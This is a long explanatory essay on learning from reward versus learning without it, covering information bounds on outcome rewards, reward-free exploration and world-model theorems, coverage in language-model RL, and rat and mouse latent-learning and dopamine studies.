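With $N$ right-or-wrong rewards, there are only $2^N$ possible sequences of results. If the starting model, the tasks and the random choices in training are all fixed, and the agent receives no other outside information, then training can end in at most $2^N$ different ways, whatever the algorithm. This makes LeCun's claim about quantity very hard to dispute for outcome reward. Suppose a language model's knowledge of grammar and the world amounts to a billion bits. To get it from outcome rewards, the model would need at least a billion rollouts, even if each had a 50% chance of success. At 10,000 tokens each, that is $10^{13}$ tokens, as many as Ord assumes for all of GPT-4's pretraining, and a model that can't yet write a sentence would succeed far less than half the time.

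The ceiling limits the amount of information, not how useful it is. Twenty bits are enough to single out one option in a million. Suppose the door robot has a million different routines, one of which opens the door. If it doesn't know which one, each attempt tests a single routine and yields about 0.00002 bits, so it may need hundreds of thousands of attempts. If its world model has already ruled out all but two equally likely routines, one attempt yields a full bit and identifies the right one. The reward for opening the door is the same in both cases, but the robot gets about 50,000 times as much information from its first attempt in the second case because of what it had already learned.

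## What has been proved about learning with and without reward

The bit count limits what an agent can learn from reward, but it doesn't give the number of attempts the agent will need. Learning theorists have proved bounds on that number, mostly for idealised worlds small enough to list. In such a world, the agent is in one of $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities that the agent doesn't know at first. The door robot's world would fit this description if its designers divided it into 1,000 situations, such as "gripper on the handle" or "chair in the way", and gave the robot 10 possible movements.

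### The price of being ready for any reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues split learning into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function, possibly one an opponent has chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from its recordings alone. Jin and colleagues proved that the number of exploratory attempts must grow as $S^2A$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For an agent that knows the reward from the start, the number needed grows only as $SA$.

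The number of attempts an agent needs scales with $SA$ if the reward is known and with $S^2A$ if it is not, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, $SA$ is 10,000 and $S^2A$ is 10 million, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The full bounds also depend on the number of steps in an attempt, $H$, and on the permitted error, $\epsilon$, so neither figure is a forecast of the attempts needed. The reward-free agent needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ attempts, and Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs at most about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$.

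The factor comes from what the agent has to estimate. Suppose the robot presses the handle and may end up in any of the 1,000 states. If it knows the reward, and so roughly what each state is worth, it needs only the average worth of the states that pressing leads to. The number of presses needed for a good average doesn't depend on the number of states, just as the sample size needed for an opinion poll doesn't depend on the number of voters. If the reward could be anything, the robot needs the probability of each of the 1,000 states, because an opponent could put the reward on the states whose probabilities it got slightly wrong. Knowing the reward therefore means the agent has to learn only one number for each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action, instead of 1,000 numbers for each.

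Jin and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing a world with one starting state, where each action leads to one of many dead ends with almost equal probabilities. To do well under every possible reward on the dead ends, the agent must learn the small differences between these probabilities. The full construction places many copies of this world at the bottom of a branching tree. A large reward at any copy would force the agent to go there, so it must have learned the differences in every copy.

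Although it is called reward-free, the exploration algorithm uses rewards that it creates itself. For each state, it sets a reward of 1 for getting there and 0 for anything else, then runs an ordinary RL algorithm until the agent can reach the state about as reliably as possible. It then collects data using a mixture of the resulting policies. It ignores states that even the best policy would rarely reach, since these can't affect the total reward much. The agent needs to explore deliberately because moving at random can take exponentially long to reach a distant state. The theorem therefore concerns learning without a reward from outside, and doesn't show that an agent can do without RL methods.

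Jin and colleagues left open whether about $SA$ attempts would be enough for an agent that had to prepare for only one reward, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration. Zhang, Ma and Singla answered this question the same year in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent explores without reward, then has to learn $N$ tasks from the same recordings, to which each task's rewards are added after exploration. It needs at most on the order of $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ attempts, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid the factor of $\log N$.

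That factor is small. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so preparing for a million tasks in the example takes roughly 140,000 attempts, again leaving out $H$ and $\epsilon$, while learning each of them separately would take 10 billion. The number of attempts reaches Jin and colleagues' 10 million only when $\log N$ reaches 1,000, or about $10^{434}$ tasks. An agent that explores without reward therefore needs the extra factor of $S$ to prepare for every conceivable reward, but not to prepare for a few million tasks.

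Zhang and colleagues' agent gives itself a bonus for each action, and the bonus shrinks as it repeats that action in the same state. It learns an estimate of the total bonus still to come, as it would learn a value function, and goes where this estimate is highest. Without rewards, the true value of every state is zero, so whatever remains of the estimate measures what the agent hasn't explored. They prove that the error on any of the $N$ tasks is no larger than this remaining estimate. The logarithm arises because the agent has to be right about all $N$ tasks at once. The chance that an average is badly wrong falls exponentially with the amount of data, so a little more data is enough for many more tasks.

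For a single task, the guarantee matches that of the reward-driven algorithm on which Zhang and colleagues based theirs. They conclude that using the reward during exploration may not speed up learning, and may matter only to an agent that has to earn reward while it learns. This conclusion depends on the algorithm they chose for comparison and on their use of worst-case bounds. Other reward-driven algorithms have better guarantees. The best guarantee for a known reward grows as $H^2$ instead of $H^5$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt, so for attempts of 100 steps the two guarantees differ by a factor of a million. The bounds also cover the hardest possible environments. In an easier one, knowing the reward can shorten exploration, because a robot looking for a door can skip the rest of the building if it finds the door in the first room.

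All these results treat states as unrelated, so what the agent learns about one state doesn't help it with any other. Real environments have more structure, which can change the comparison. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that the gap disappears for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of each state and action.

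### A model that is right only where it matters

An agent can pursue a single goal even if most of its world model is wrong. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out exactly how wrong the model can be. Two of the four authors, David Silver and Satinder Singh, later co-wrote "Reward is enough", which argues that a reward-seeking agent should use its limited capacity for the distinctions that matter to it. The value equivalence principle formalizes that idea.

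The definition uses the update that trains a value function. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,]$$

where the average is over the actions $\pi$ might take in state $s$ and the next states $s'$ that might follow. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the world for all of them. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions can't tell the model from the truth.

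Such a model may describe the environment very inaccurately. Suppose that pressing the handle leaves the door fully open half the time and shut the other half, and that a half-open door is worth half as much as an open one, while a shut door is worth nothing. A model that always predicts a half-open door gives the right average value, even though the door is never half open. The model also doesn't need to predict which way a chair will fall if both ways are worth the same.

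Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly the set of acceptable models shrinks as the agent requires more of its model. In the world of 1,000 states and 10 actions, a complete model has 9.99 million free numbers, because each of the 10,000 combinations of state and action has 1,000 probabilities that must sum to 1. Requiring the model to give the right average for one value function, whichever action the agent takes, fixes up to 10,000 of these numbers. The other 9.98 million can take any values that still form valid probabilities. This is the same reduction, by a factor of about 1,000, that a known reward brings in Jin and colleagues' theorem. Each further value function that isn't a combination of earlier ones fixes up to 10,000 more numbers, and after 999 value functions only the true model remains.

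The saving matters most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that training for predictive accuracy can miss a model that handles the chosen policies and values perfectly, even when the network could represent one. Training for accuracy spreads the errors over everything, including things that don't affect value. They tested this on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions, trained some models for accuracy and others for value equivalence, and had an agent plan with each. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was low. They also interpret MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as an application of the principle.

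The resulting model depends on observations as well as reward. To train it, the agent compares the model's average with $r + \gamma v(s')$ for the next state it observed, so observations supply most of the data and the value function determines what the model keeps from them. The agent also has to know which policies and value functions it will need. These change as it improves, and they change completely if its owner gives it a different reward. The robot that expects half-open doors will do badly when its owner asks it to stop a draught, because that requires a shut door.

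### What competence at many goals requires

As the number of value functions grows, the possible error in the model shrinks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that doesn't assume any particular kind of training. If an agent is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of the world's transition probabilities, and anyone can extract that model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

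Their goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to succeed at every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. From its policy one can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of any transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the door opens on 70% of presses. If the robot succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent at goals with 100 sub-goals, its policy is enough to calculate that probability to within 7 percentage points. With 1,000 sub-goals, the error shrinks to 2 points. The error is also 2 points for a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent, if its goals have 10,000 sub-goals. For very rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability itself.

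The proof works by offering the agent bets. The robot's goal might be to press the handle 100 times and bet, with its first movement, on whether the door will open more than 60 times or at most 60. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome, so its choice switches as the number in the bet rises past 70. The switching point gives the probability that the door opens when the handle is pressed. The same procedure works for every transition in the world, whatever the agent's architecture.

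The conclusion holds only for agents with goals that take several steps. An agent whose goals are all immediate doesn't need a world model. To push the handle down with its next movement, a robot needs to know only which movement is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of a perfect agent of this kind gives no information about these probabilities.

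The extraction was also tested on agents that don't meet the condition for every goal, since agents that do are hard to find. The agents were trained on increasing amounts of recorded random movement in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate in the formula.

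The theorem shows that LeCun is right about the need for a world model in any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. It also supports Silver's hypothesis that the pursuit of reward produces the other abilities, because an agent that learned to achieve enough goals from reward would have to acquire a world model. But the theorem doesn't establish how the agent gets the information. If each of the 9.99 million numbers in the example took even one bit to determine, an agent that learned only from outcome rewards would need at least 9.99 million attempts. Reward therefore becomes a less plausible source of the knowledge as the range of goals widens.

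The theorem also proves less than its title suggests. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the entire state of the world, which a robot with a camera cannot do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. The definition of "general" requires skill at betting on how often an event will happen, such as a door opening, and a useful household robot might not have that skill.

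### Why outcome reward needs a good starting model

A bound that grows with the number of states is useless for a language model. If the state is the text so far, there are more states after a few dozen tokens than any computer could list. Theorists who study RL on language models therefore use coverage, a measure of how likely the pretrained model is to produce a good response.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

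$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy under an objective that rewards success and penalises drifting away from the starting model. A small coefficient means good coverage. If the best policy almost always gives a response that the starting model gives once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million, which is also roughly how many responses one would have to draw before the good one appeared by chance.

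Foster and colleagues count the responses an algorithm generates separately from the rewards it receives. They prove that the number of responses must be at least on the order of the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by the strength of the penalty for drifting. This holds for every algorithm in their framework, even one that may sample from any policy it could learn, not only from the starting model. The number of rewards need not depend on coverage. An existing algorithm that explores deliberately needs on the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$ rewards, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response.

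The reward and computing requirements can differ because Foster and colleagues assume that the best policy depends on these features in a simple, linear way. With ten features and a permitted error of 0.1, on the order of 10,000 rewards for well-chosen responses are enough to work out which features are good, whether the coverage coefficient is a million or a trillion. But the model still has to generate responses until it finds one with those features. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses the starting model to narrow the search. It needs few rewards, and its computing requirements grow only polynomially with the coefficient.

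This qualifies the argument from bits. A weak starting model mainly increases the computation RL needs, and a good enough algorithm could avoid most of the increase in rewards. Common algorithms don't avoid it. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Online DPO, a standard method that learns from whatever responses the current model produces, also needs a number of rewards that grows with the coverage coefficient. The coin-toss arithmetic of the previous section applies in full to such a method.

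The linear assumption corresponds to a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning behaves in a similar way, but the proof doesn't cover models whose internal features change during RL. They also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm can explore token by token, so it needs coverage only of single tokens, not of whole responses. For example, if the starting model gives each correct token in a 100-token response a probability of one half, it gives the whole response a probability of only about $10^{-30}$.

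Pretraining is the obvious source of good coverage, and Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* why next-token prediction provides it. Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, but this can be a poor guide to how well the model will do after RL. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every problem a probability of about one in a thousand, or 10 bits of surprise. Another gives the right answer a probability of one on half the problems and about one in a million, or 20 bits, on the rest. Their average surprise is the same. But with 5,000 attempts per problem, the first model would solve almost all the problems and the second only about half.

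Block and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for RL to succeed after pretraining. The same holds for Best-of-N, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They also show that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. In particular, the guarantee for coverage avoids a spurious dependence on the length of the text. A model can therefore become a good starting point for RL while its predictions are still imperfect.

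These theorems give LeCun's order of training its best mathematical support. If an agent gets only outcome rewards, it should first learn by some other means to succeed occasionally. The theorems don't require that means to be prediction, however. Earning rewards on easier tasks first could also give an agent good coverage of harder ones, which is the purpose of ordering tasks from easy to hard. Experiments have to determine whether real language models have enough coverage for RL to give them new abilities.

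Giving the reward only at the end may matter surprisingly little if the data have good coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about coverage, learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from a reward for each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. An agent with enough varied attempts can work out what a step contributed by comparing attempts that include it with attempts that don't.

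Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show where stepwise rewards could come from. If the agent can check final answers or complete an attempt from any point, it can estimate how much better a given step is than the average step its policy would take there. They prove that this difference, called the advantage, can serve as an optimal reward for the step. No human has to grade the reasoning, though the extra attempts take computing power. They suggest that if stepwise rewards work better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in current algorithms, not a lack of information in outcomes.

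The polynomial factors that this result ignores can be large. For an attempt of $H$ = 10,000 steps, a factor of $H$ is 10,000 and a factor of $H^2$ is 100 million. A theorist can ignore such factors because exponential growth would be far worse, but a company that pays for the computing can't. The result is therefore compatible with the count of bits, in which a stepwise reward can supply up to $H$ times as much information as an outcome reward.

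### Recovering the state of the world without reward

The theorems about coverage show how prediction can help an agent with a reward it is given later. LeCun makes the stronger claim that prediction alone can give an agent a usable picture of the world. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove a version of this claim for LeJEPA, a recent form of LeCun's joint-embedding architecture.

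The setting is a world with a few hidden quantities, such as the angles of a robot's joints, which a camera turns into images in some complicated way. LeJEPA trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers. The first aim of training is that two images from nearby moments should get similar lists. The second is that the lists for all the images together should follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in every direction. Without the second aim, the encoder could give every image the same list, which would satisfy the first aim perfectly but be useless.

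Klindt and colleagues prove that if the hidden quantities are independent and Gaussian, and each drifts randomly from one moment to the next in the same way, the best possible encoder recovers them exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. The encoder gets no labels, rewards or information about how the camera works.

The proof works by showing that distortion makes nearby moments less alike. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a hidden quantity at one moment and the same quantity at the next. Any number the encoder computes can be split into a part that is linear in the hidden quantities, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between the two moments, these parts have correlations of $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. An encoder that makes nearby images as similar as possible must therefore use only the linear part.

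They also prove that, among worlds with independent quantities, random noise of this simple kind and statistics that don't change over time, only Gaussian ones guarantee this linear recovery. In the others, the most stable feature keeps the order of a hidden quantity's values but distorts their scale. A further theorem shows that small failures in training cause only small errors in recovery. Another shows that an agent can plan as well with the recovered quantities as with the true ones, provided that the costs it minimises don't change when the coordinates rotate.

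The guarantee covers only the encoder, so the agent must still learn what actions do. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained network. The door robot's world would break several other assumptions, since a handle has hard stops at both ends and the door's position depends on whether somebody has pressed the handle. Klindt and colleagues list dependent quantities among the open questions.

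Their robot-arm test shows what can happen when the data don't meet the theorem's requirements. They trained encoders on 100,000 pairs of small images of a simulated arm with two joints. In one condition they set the joint angles at random, as the theorem requires. In the other they took the angles from 10,000 recorded episodes in which a policy trained by RL moved the arm towards targets. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of the variation that a linear formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

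Klindt and colleagues report that the joint angles predicted the encoder's numbers with a total $R^2$ that reached 0.95 after training on random angles, but never exceeded 0.50 after training on data from the goal-seeking policy. An agent needs the reverse prediction, from the encoder's numbers to the angles, to locate its arm. That prediction suffered less when the two images were eight frames apart, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and 0.78 for the two angles. With consecutive frames, $R^2$ fell to 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist, because the arm had barely moved between frames and matching them taught the encoder almost nothing. This loss of information also affected planning. Straight paths through the encoder's numbers became nearly straight arm movements after training on random angles, but produced detours after training on the policy's data.

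The test doesn't isolate the effect of pursuing a goal, because the policy's data differed from the ideal in several ways. The angles weren't Gaussian, the two joints moved at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a half circle, where different angles produce the same picture. Klindt and colleagues also tested every encoder on images with randomly set angles, which favoured the encoders trained on such images.

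Even so, the result is consistent with the theorems on exploration. A policy that pursues one goal visits the states that matter for that goal, so its recordings are poor data for learning everything else. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting pretraining data with movement close to an undirected random walk. This is good advice for an arm with two joints, because random movement soon takes it everywhere it can go. Jin and colleagues' method, which invents a reward for each hard-to-reach state, is better in a building, where random movement may never open a door.

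## What animals learn without reward

The theorems describe how much an agent can learn before it knows its reward, but they apply to idealised worlds. Psychologists have looked for this kind of learning in animals since the 1920s, starting with rats in mazes. At the time, many believed that learning consists of strengthening connections between what an animal senses and what it does. In one version of this stimulus-response theory, a connection grows stronger when food, or relief from some other need, soon follows the action. Policy gradients similarly make rewarded actions more likely. Under this version of the theory, a rat that never finds food in a maze should learn almost nothing about the way through it.

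### Rats that found the food late

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day and counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end from the first day. Two other groups ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run, until Blodgett put food in the maze on the third day for one group and the seventh for the other. These two groups' errors hardly fell before then, but fell steeply in the days after their first meal in the maze. Blodgett called what they had learned before the food appeared "latent learning".

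Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a late-fed group found it only from day 11. The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors, while the never-fed rats improved only slightly in 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The late-fed rats improved dramatically on day 12, after one meal in the maze. By then they had caught up with the always-fed rats, according to an online textbook from the University of Central Florida.

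The sudden fall in errors on day 12 suggests earlier learning, because one meal seems too little to teach the route. If each of the 14 units offers two equally likely turns, specifying the full route takes 14 bits. A rat that finds food in the goal box learns roughly one bit, that the box is worth reaching. The always-fed rats needed many meals to do as well. So the late-fed rats must have learned most of the route from what they saw and did on earlier runs.

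Tolman thought they had built a "cognitive map" of the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, a 2026 modelling paper, uses a more precise idea. The successor representation $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to place $s'$ from place $s$, with later visits counting for less. The value of each place is then

$$v(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

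where $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving at $s'$. A rat can learn $M$ by wandering, without any reward. While every $R$ is zero, every value is zero and no turn is better than another. Suppose that the correct turn leads to the goal box in three steps and a blind alley delays the rat by four more. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9 per step and a reward of 1 in the box, the correct turn is worth 0.81 and the blind alley 0.53. One meal changes $R$ at a single place, and the values change throughout the maze.

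This account also predicts that how an animal explores matters, because $M$ records where the animal's own habits took it. The paper cites an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the kind of unrewarded exposure strongly affected how well rats later learned with reward. Some rats only got used to confinement, while others explored the maze until they reached the empty place where food would later appear.

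### Whether a hidden reward did the teaching

The rats never fed in the maze improved a little, so perhaps something else rewarded them. *Tell me why*, a 2024 review of memory research, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward. Blodgett's rats were also fed after they got out. Exploring somewhere new might be rewarding too.

A small reward could explain even the sudden drop in errors. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) describes a proposal by the psychologists Meehl and MacCorquodale. They proposed that a rat acquires a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than of entering the blind alley, even before it finds food in the maze. Once it finds food there, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food, which adds to the rat's hunger and multiplies the strength of both habits. If the habits have strengths of 1.2 and 1.0,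 and the multiplier rises from 1 to 5, the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 1.0. The rat then makes far fewer errors without having learned anything new about the turns.

Philip Jensen's experiments suggest that the rats may have learned something simpler than a map. In one, rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while control rats stayed in a small practice maze. When food was introduced, the explorers did better. In a maze without blind alleys, exploration gave no advantage. Jensen concluded that rats learn to avoid blind alleys because the sights and smells there lose their attraction while the rat is shut in with them. The groups were small, with 21 rats in the experiment that found an advantage, so the lack of an effect elsewhere isn't strong evidence. But if confinement is unpleasant, it acts as a negative reward, and learning to avoid it is still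 learning from reward.

By 1951, one review listed 76 references on latent learning. Philip Jensen reports that experiments in which rats explored before any food appeared mostly agreed, with a few failures to replicate. Experiments with food or water present that the rats didn't yet need gave highly contradictory results. Robert Jensen examined 48 introductory textbooks in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (2006) and rejected both the common claim that the classic experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and the claim that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. He is right about the original mazes, because correct turns got rats out sooner, which could itself have been a reward.

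A better design gives the same hidden reward for every choice. Spence and Lippitt, at Iowa, used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. They fed and watered their rats before each session, so the rats needed neither. After every run, the rat went to a cage with other rats, whichever arm it had chosen. The researchers later made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial after that, the hungry rats went left more often and the thirsty rats went right more often.

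*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* reports a similar result with salt. On alternate days, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. The researchers then removed both drinks and let the rats choose a compartment. Normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water, but rats short of sodium preferred the salt one. When the researchers swapped which rats lacked sodium, the preferences swapped too. A single stored preference wouldn't reverse this way, even if a stronger drive multiplied it. The rats had learned which taste belonged to which place, and their present need determined how they used that knowledge.

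The evidence that rats form a map with distances and directions is weaker. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked the route and offered new paths fanning out in different directions. More rats chose a path that pointed close to the food than chose any other path. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that the result replicates poorly and gives little evidence that rats take shortcuts. An animal can learn which places lead to which others, which is all the successor representation needs, without learning the straight line between them.

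### The same pictures with and without water

In maze experiments, researchers infer learning from behaviour. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*) looked for signs of learning directly in the visual cortex of mice, recording about 20,000 to 90,000 neurons at once. The mice ran on a floating ball through virtual corridors with photographs on the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other.

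In the rewarded group, thirsty mice could get water after a sound in one of the two corridors. After about two weeks, they licked in anticipation in that corridor and not in the other. The unrewarded mice saw the same pictures and heard the same sounds for a similar time, but they weren't thirsty and got no water. A control group ran through corridors with striped walls. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each neuron distinguished two corridors by

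$$d' = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)/2}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are its average activity in the two corridors and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much that activity varies. They counted a neuron as selective if its averages differed by at least 0.3 of this typical variation in either direction.

Many new selective neurons appeared in the medial visual areas, a group of regions near the middle of the brain. They appeared in mice with and without reward, but not in the mice that saw stripes. If Zhong and colleagues had studied only the rewarded mice, they might have concluded that the task caused the change, because the neurons changed as the mice mastered it.

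The unrewarded mice also developed finer distinctions. When the researchers introduced a different section of the leaf photograph, rewarded mice at first licked for it too, then learned that it brought no water. In both groups, neural responses to the two leaf pictures became more distinct. The pictures had never differed in value for the unrewarded mice, so no reward, hidden or otherwise, could have favoured telling them apart. Burfoot's rabbit was in the same situation, since it had to notice leaf shapes before they mattered.

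Zhong and colleagues did find one signal only in the rewarded mice, and it resembled a prediction of reward. Some neurons in the visual areas towards the front became active as the mouse ran through the rewarded corridor, then stopped responding when the water came. Their activity began rising several seconds before the first lick, and in the new leaf corridor it was higher on runs when the mouse licked.

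They trained new mice to test whether the unrewarded learning was useful. Eleven first ran through the picture corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through striped corridors, and five had no such preparation. All 23 then trained for five days with water as a reward. On the first day, the water came without licking. On the first day they had to lick for it, the mice that knew the pictures could tell the rewarded corridor from the other, and one of them stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten runs. The other two groups couldn't tell the corridors apart that day, so practice at running in virtual reality doesn't explain the advantage. But by the fifth day, all three groups did well.

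Ten days of looking therefore saved the mice a few days of rewarded training, but didn't let them learn anything the others couldn't. The task was easy enough to learn from reward within a week, so the experiment can't show what would happen on a task where an untrained animal almost never succeeds. The groups were also small. Reward may matter more in other parts of the visual system. In *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020) found that pairing a stimulus with reward strengthened its representation in the first cortical area that receives visual input. Zhong and colleagues saw little change there in the overall share of selective neurons.

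### Dopamine and unexpected events

The activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain is one of the closest matches between a brain and an RL algorithm. In the classical account, short bursts from these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Temporal-difference learning uses the same kind of error to correct its value estimates. If a rat expects two drops of milk and gets three, the neurons fire more. If it gets two, they don't respond, and if it gets one, their activity drops. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, describes this pattern and notes that a delayed reward causes a drop at the expected time and a burst when it arrives. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (2017) treats these errors as teaching signals, because an animal learns little from a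 reward it fully expected.

This explanation does not account for dopamine responses when an expected reward is replaced by another of equal value. In 2017 Takahashi and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in rats responded when the flavour of a milk reward changed unexpectedly, even though the rats liked both flavours equally. A 2024 paper from the same laboratory, *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, reports such responses in both rats and humans. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues found in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019) that the pattern of activity across many of these neurons also carries information about what was unexpected.

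In sensory preconditioning, an animal learns a link between two neutral events. This is stronger evidence of learning without reward than a brain response to an event, which doesn't prove that the brain learns from it. A researcher might play a rat a tone before a light several times, without food, and then pair the light alone with food. If the rat later looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have linked the tone and light before either had any value. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes dopamine responses to such a tone, even though the tone had never come before food. These responses depend on a learned model of which event leads to which.

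In 2017, Sharpe and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons while rats experienced neutral events in sequence, and the rats learned links between the events that they would not otherwise have learned. This could still be reward learning if the stimulation made the first event valuable. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a 2020 follow-up, tested for value directly. Animals will usually work to obtain a cue that has value of its own, but the rats did not work for a cue paired with the stimulation, although the same cue made them look for food.

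The follow-up also tested a case where the two explanations predict opposite results. Rats given a neutral pairing 48 times, instead of the usual 12, later respond less to the first cue. If dopamine added value, extra bursts should make them respond more. If it strengthened the link between the events, extra bursts should make responding drop after fewer pairings, which is what happened.

Drug experiments suggest that dopamine is also needed for normal learning of this kind. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) blocked one of two types of dopamine receptor while rats learned to link two neutral events. The researchers then paired one of the events with a mild shock. When they presented the other event, these rats showed less fear than rats not given the drug.

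These findings suggest that the same dopamine neurons help with both reward and prediction, rather than a separate system handling prediction. Horde's demons similarly use one update rule to predict reward, brightness or bumps. An unexpected flavour may be slightly rewarding because it is new. If so, some of the responses would fit the classical account, though that is harder to argue for the cues that rats wouldn't work to obtain. What the animal learns still differs in the two cases, because a tone comes before a light whether the rat is hungry or full, while the value of food depends on the rat's needs.

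### What evolution had already supplied

All of these animals were born with some structure already in their brains. Two of the mice in Zhong and colleagues' recordings had grown up in complete darkness, and the researchers saw no difference between them and the others. Two mice are too few to establish much, but the observation fits Zador's argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Zador argues that animals are born with highly structured brain wiring, which lets them learn very quickly, and that most of their behaviour doesn't come from clever learning, whether supervised or unsupervised. Machine-learning researchers often infer instead that animals must rely on unsupervised learning, because they manage with so few labelled examples.

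The genome can't specify every connection in the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each chosen from four, so it can store at most about 6 billion bits. Hinton's argument about lifetime learning uses a figure of $10^{14}$ synapses, which would leave the genome with one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses, even if it encoded nothing else. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". The genome has to store compact rules for wiring a brain instead, and he suspects such rules would also help artificial networks learn quickly.

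This explanation weakens LeCun's argument from infants. A baby may learn from observation that unsupported objects fall, but evolution may have supplied part of that expectation or made it very easy to acquire. Evolution may likewise have helped the teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours. Innate wiring can't encode a particular photograph or maze, though, so it doesn't account for what Zhong's mice learned.

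Evolution works through something very like an outcome reward. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving offspring, but the number of offspring is settled only over a whole life and doesn't show which genes helped. If each life supplied one bit, a million animals in each of a million generations could supply at most $10^{12}$ bits, more than a hundred times what the human genome can hold. The true amount must be far smaller, because relatives share most of their genes and many deaths are bad luck. Even so, the calculation shows how a signal with very little information per life could produce a complicated brain over enough lives.

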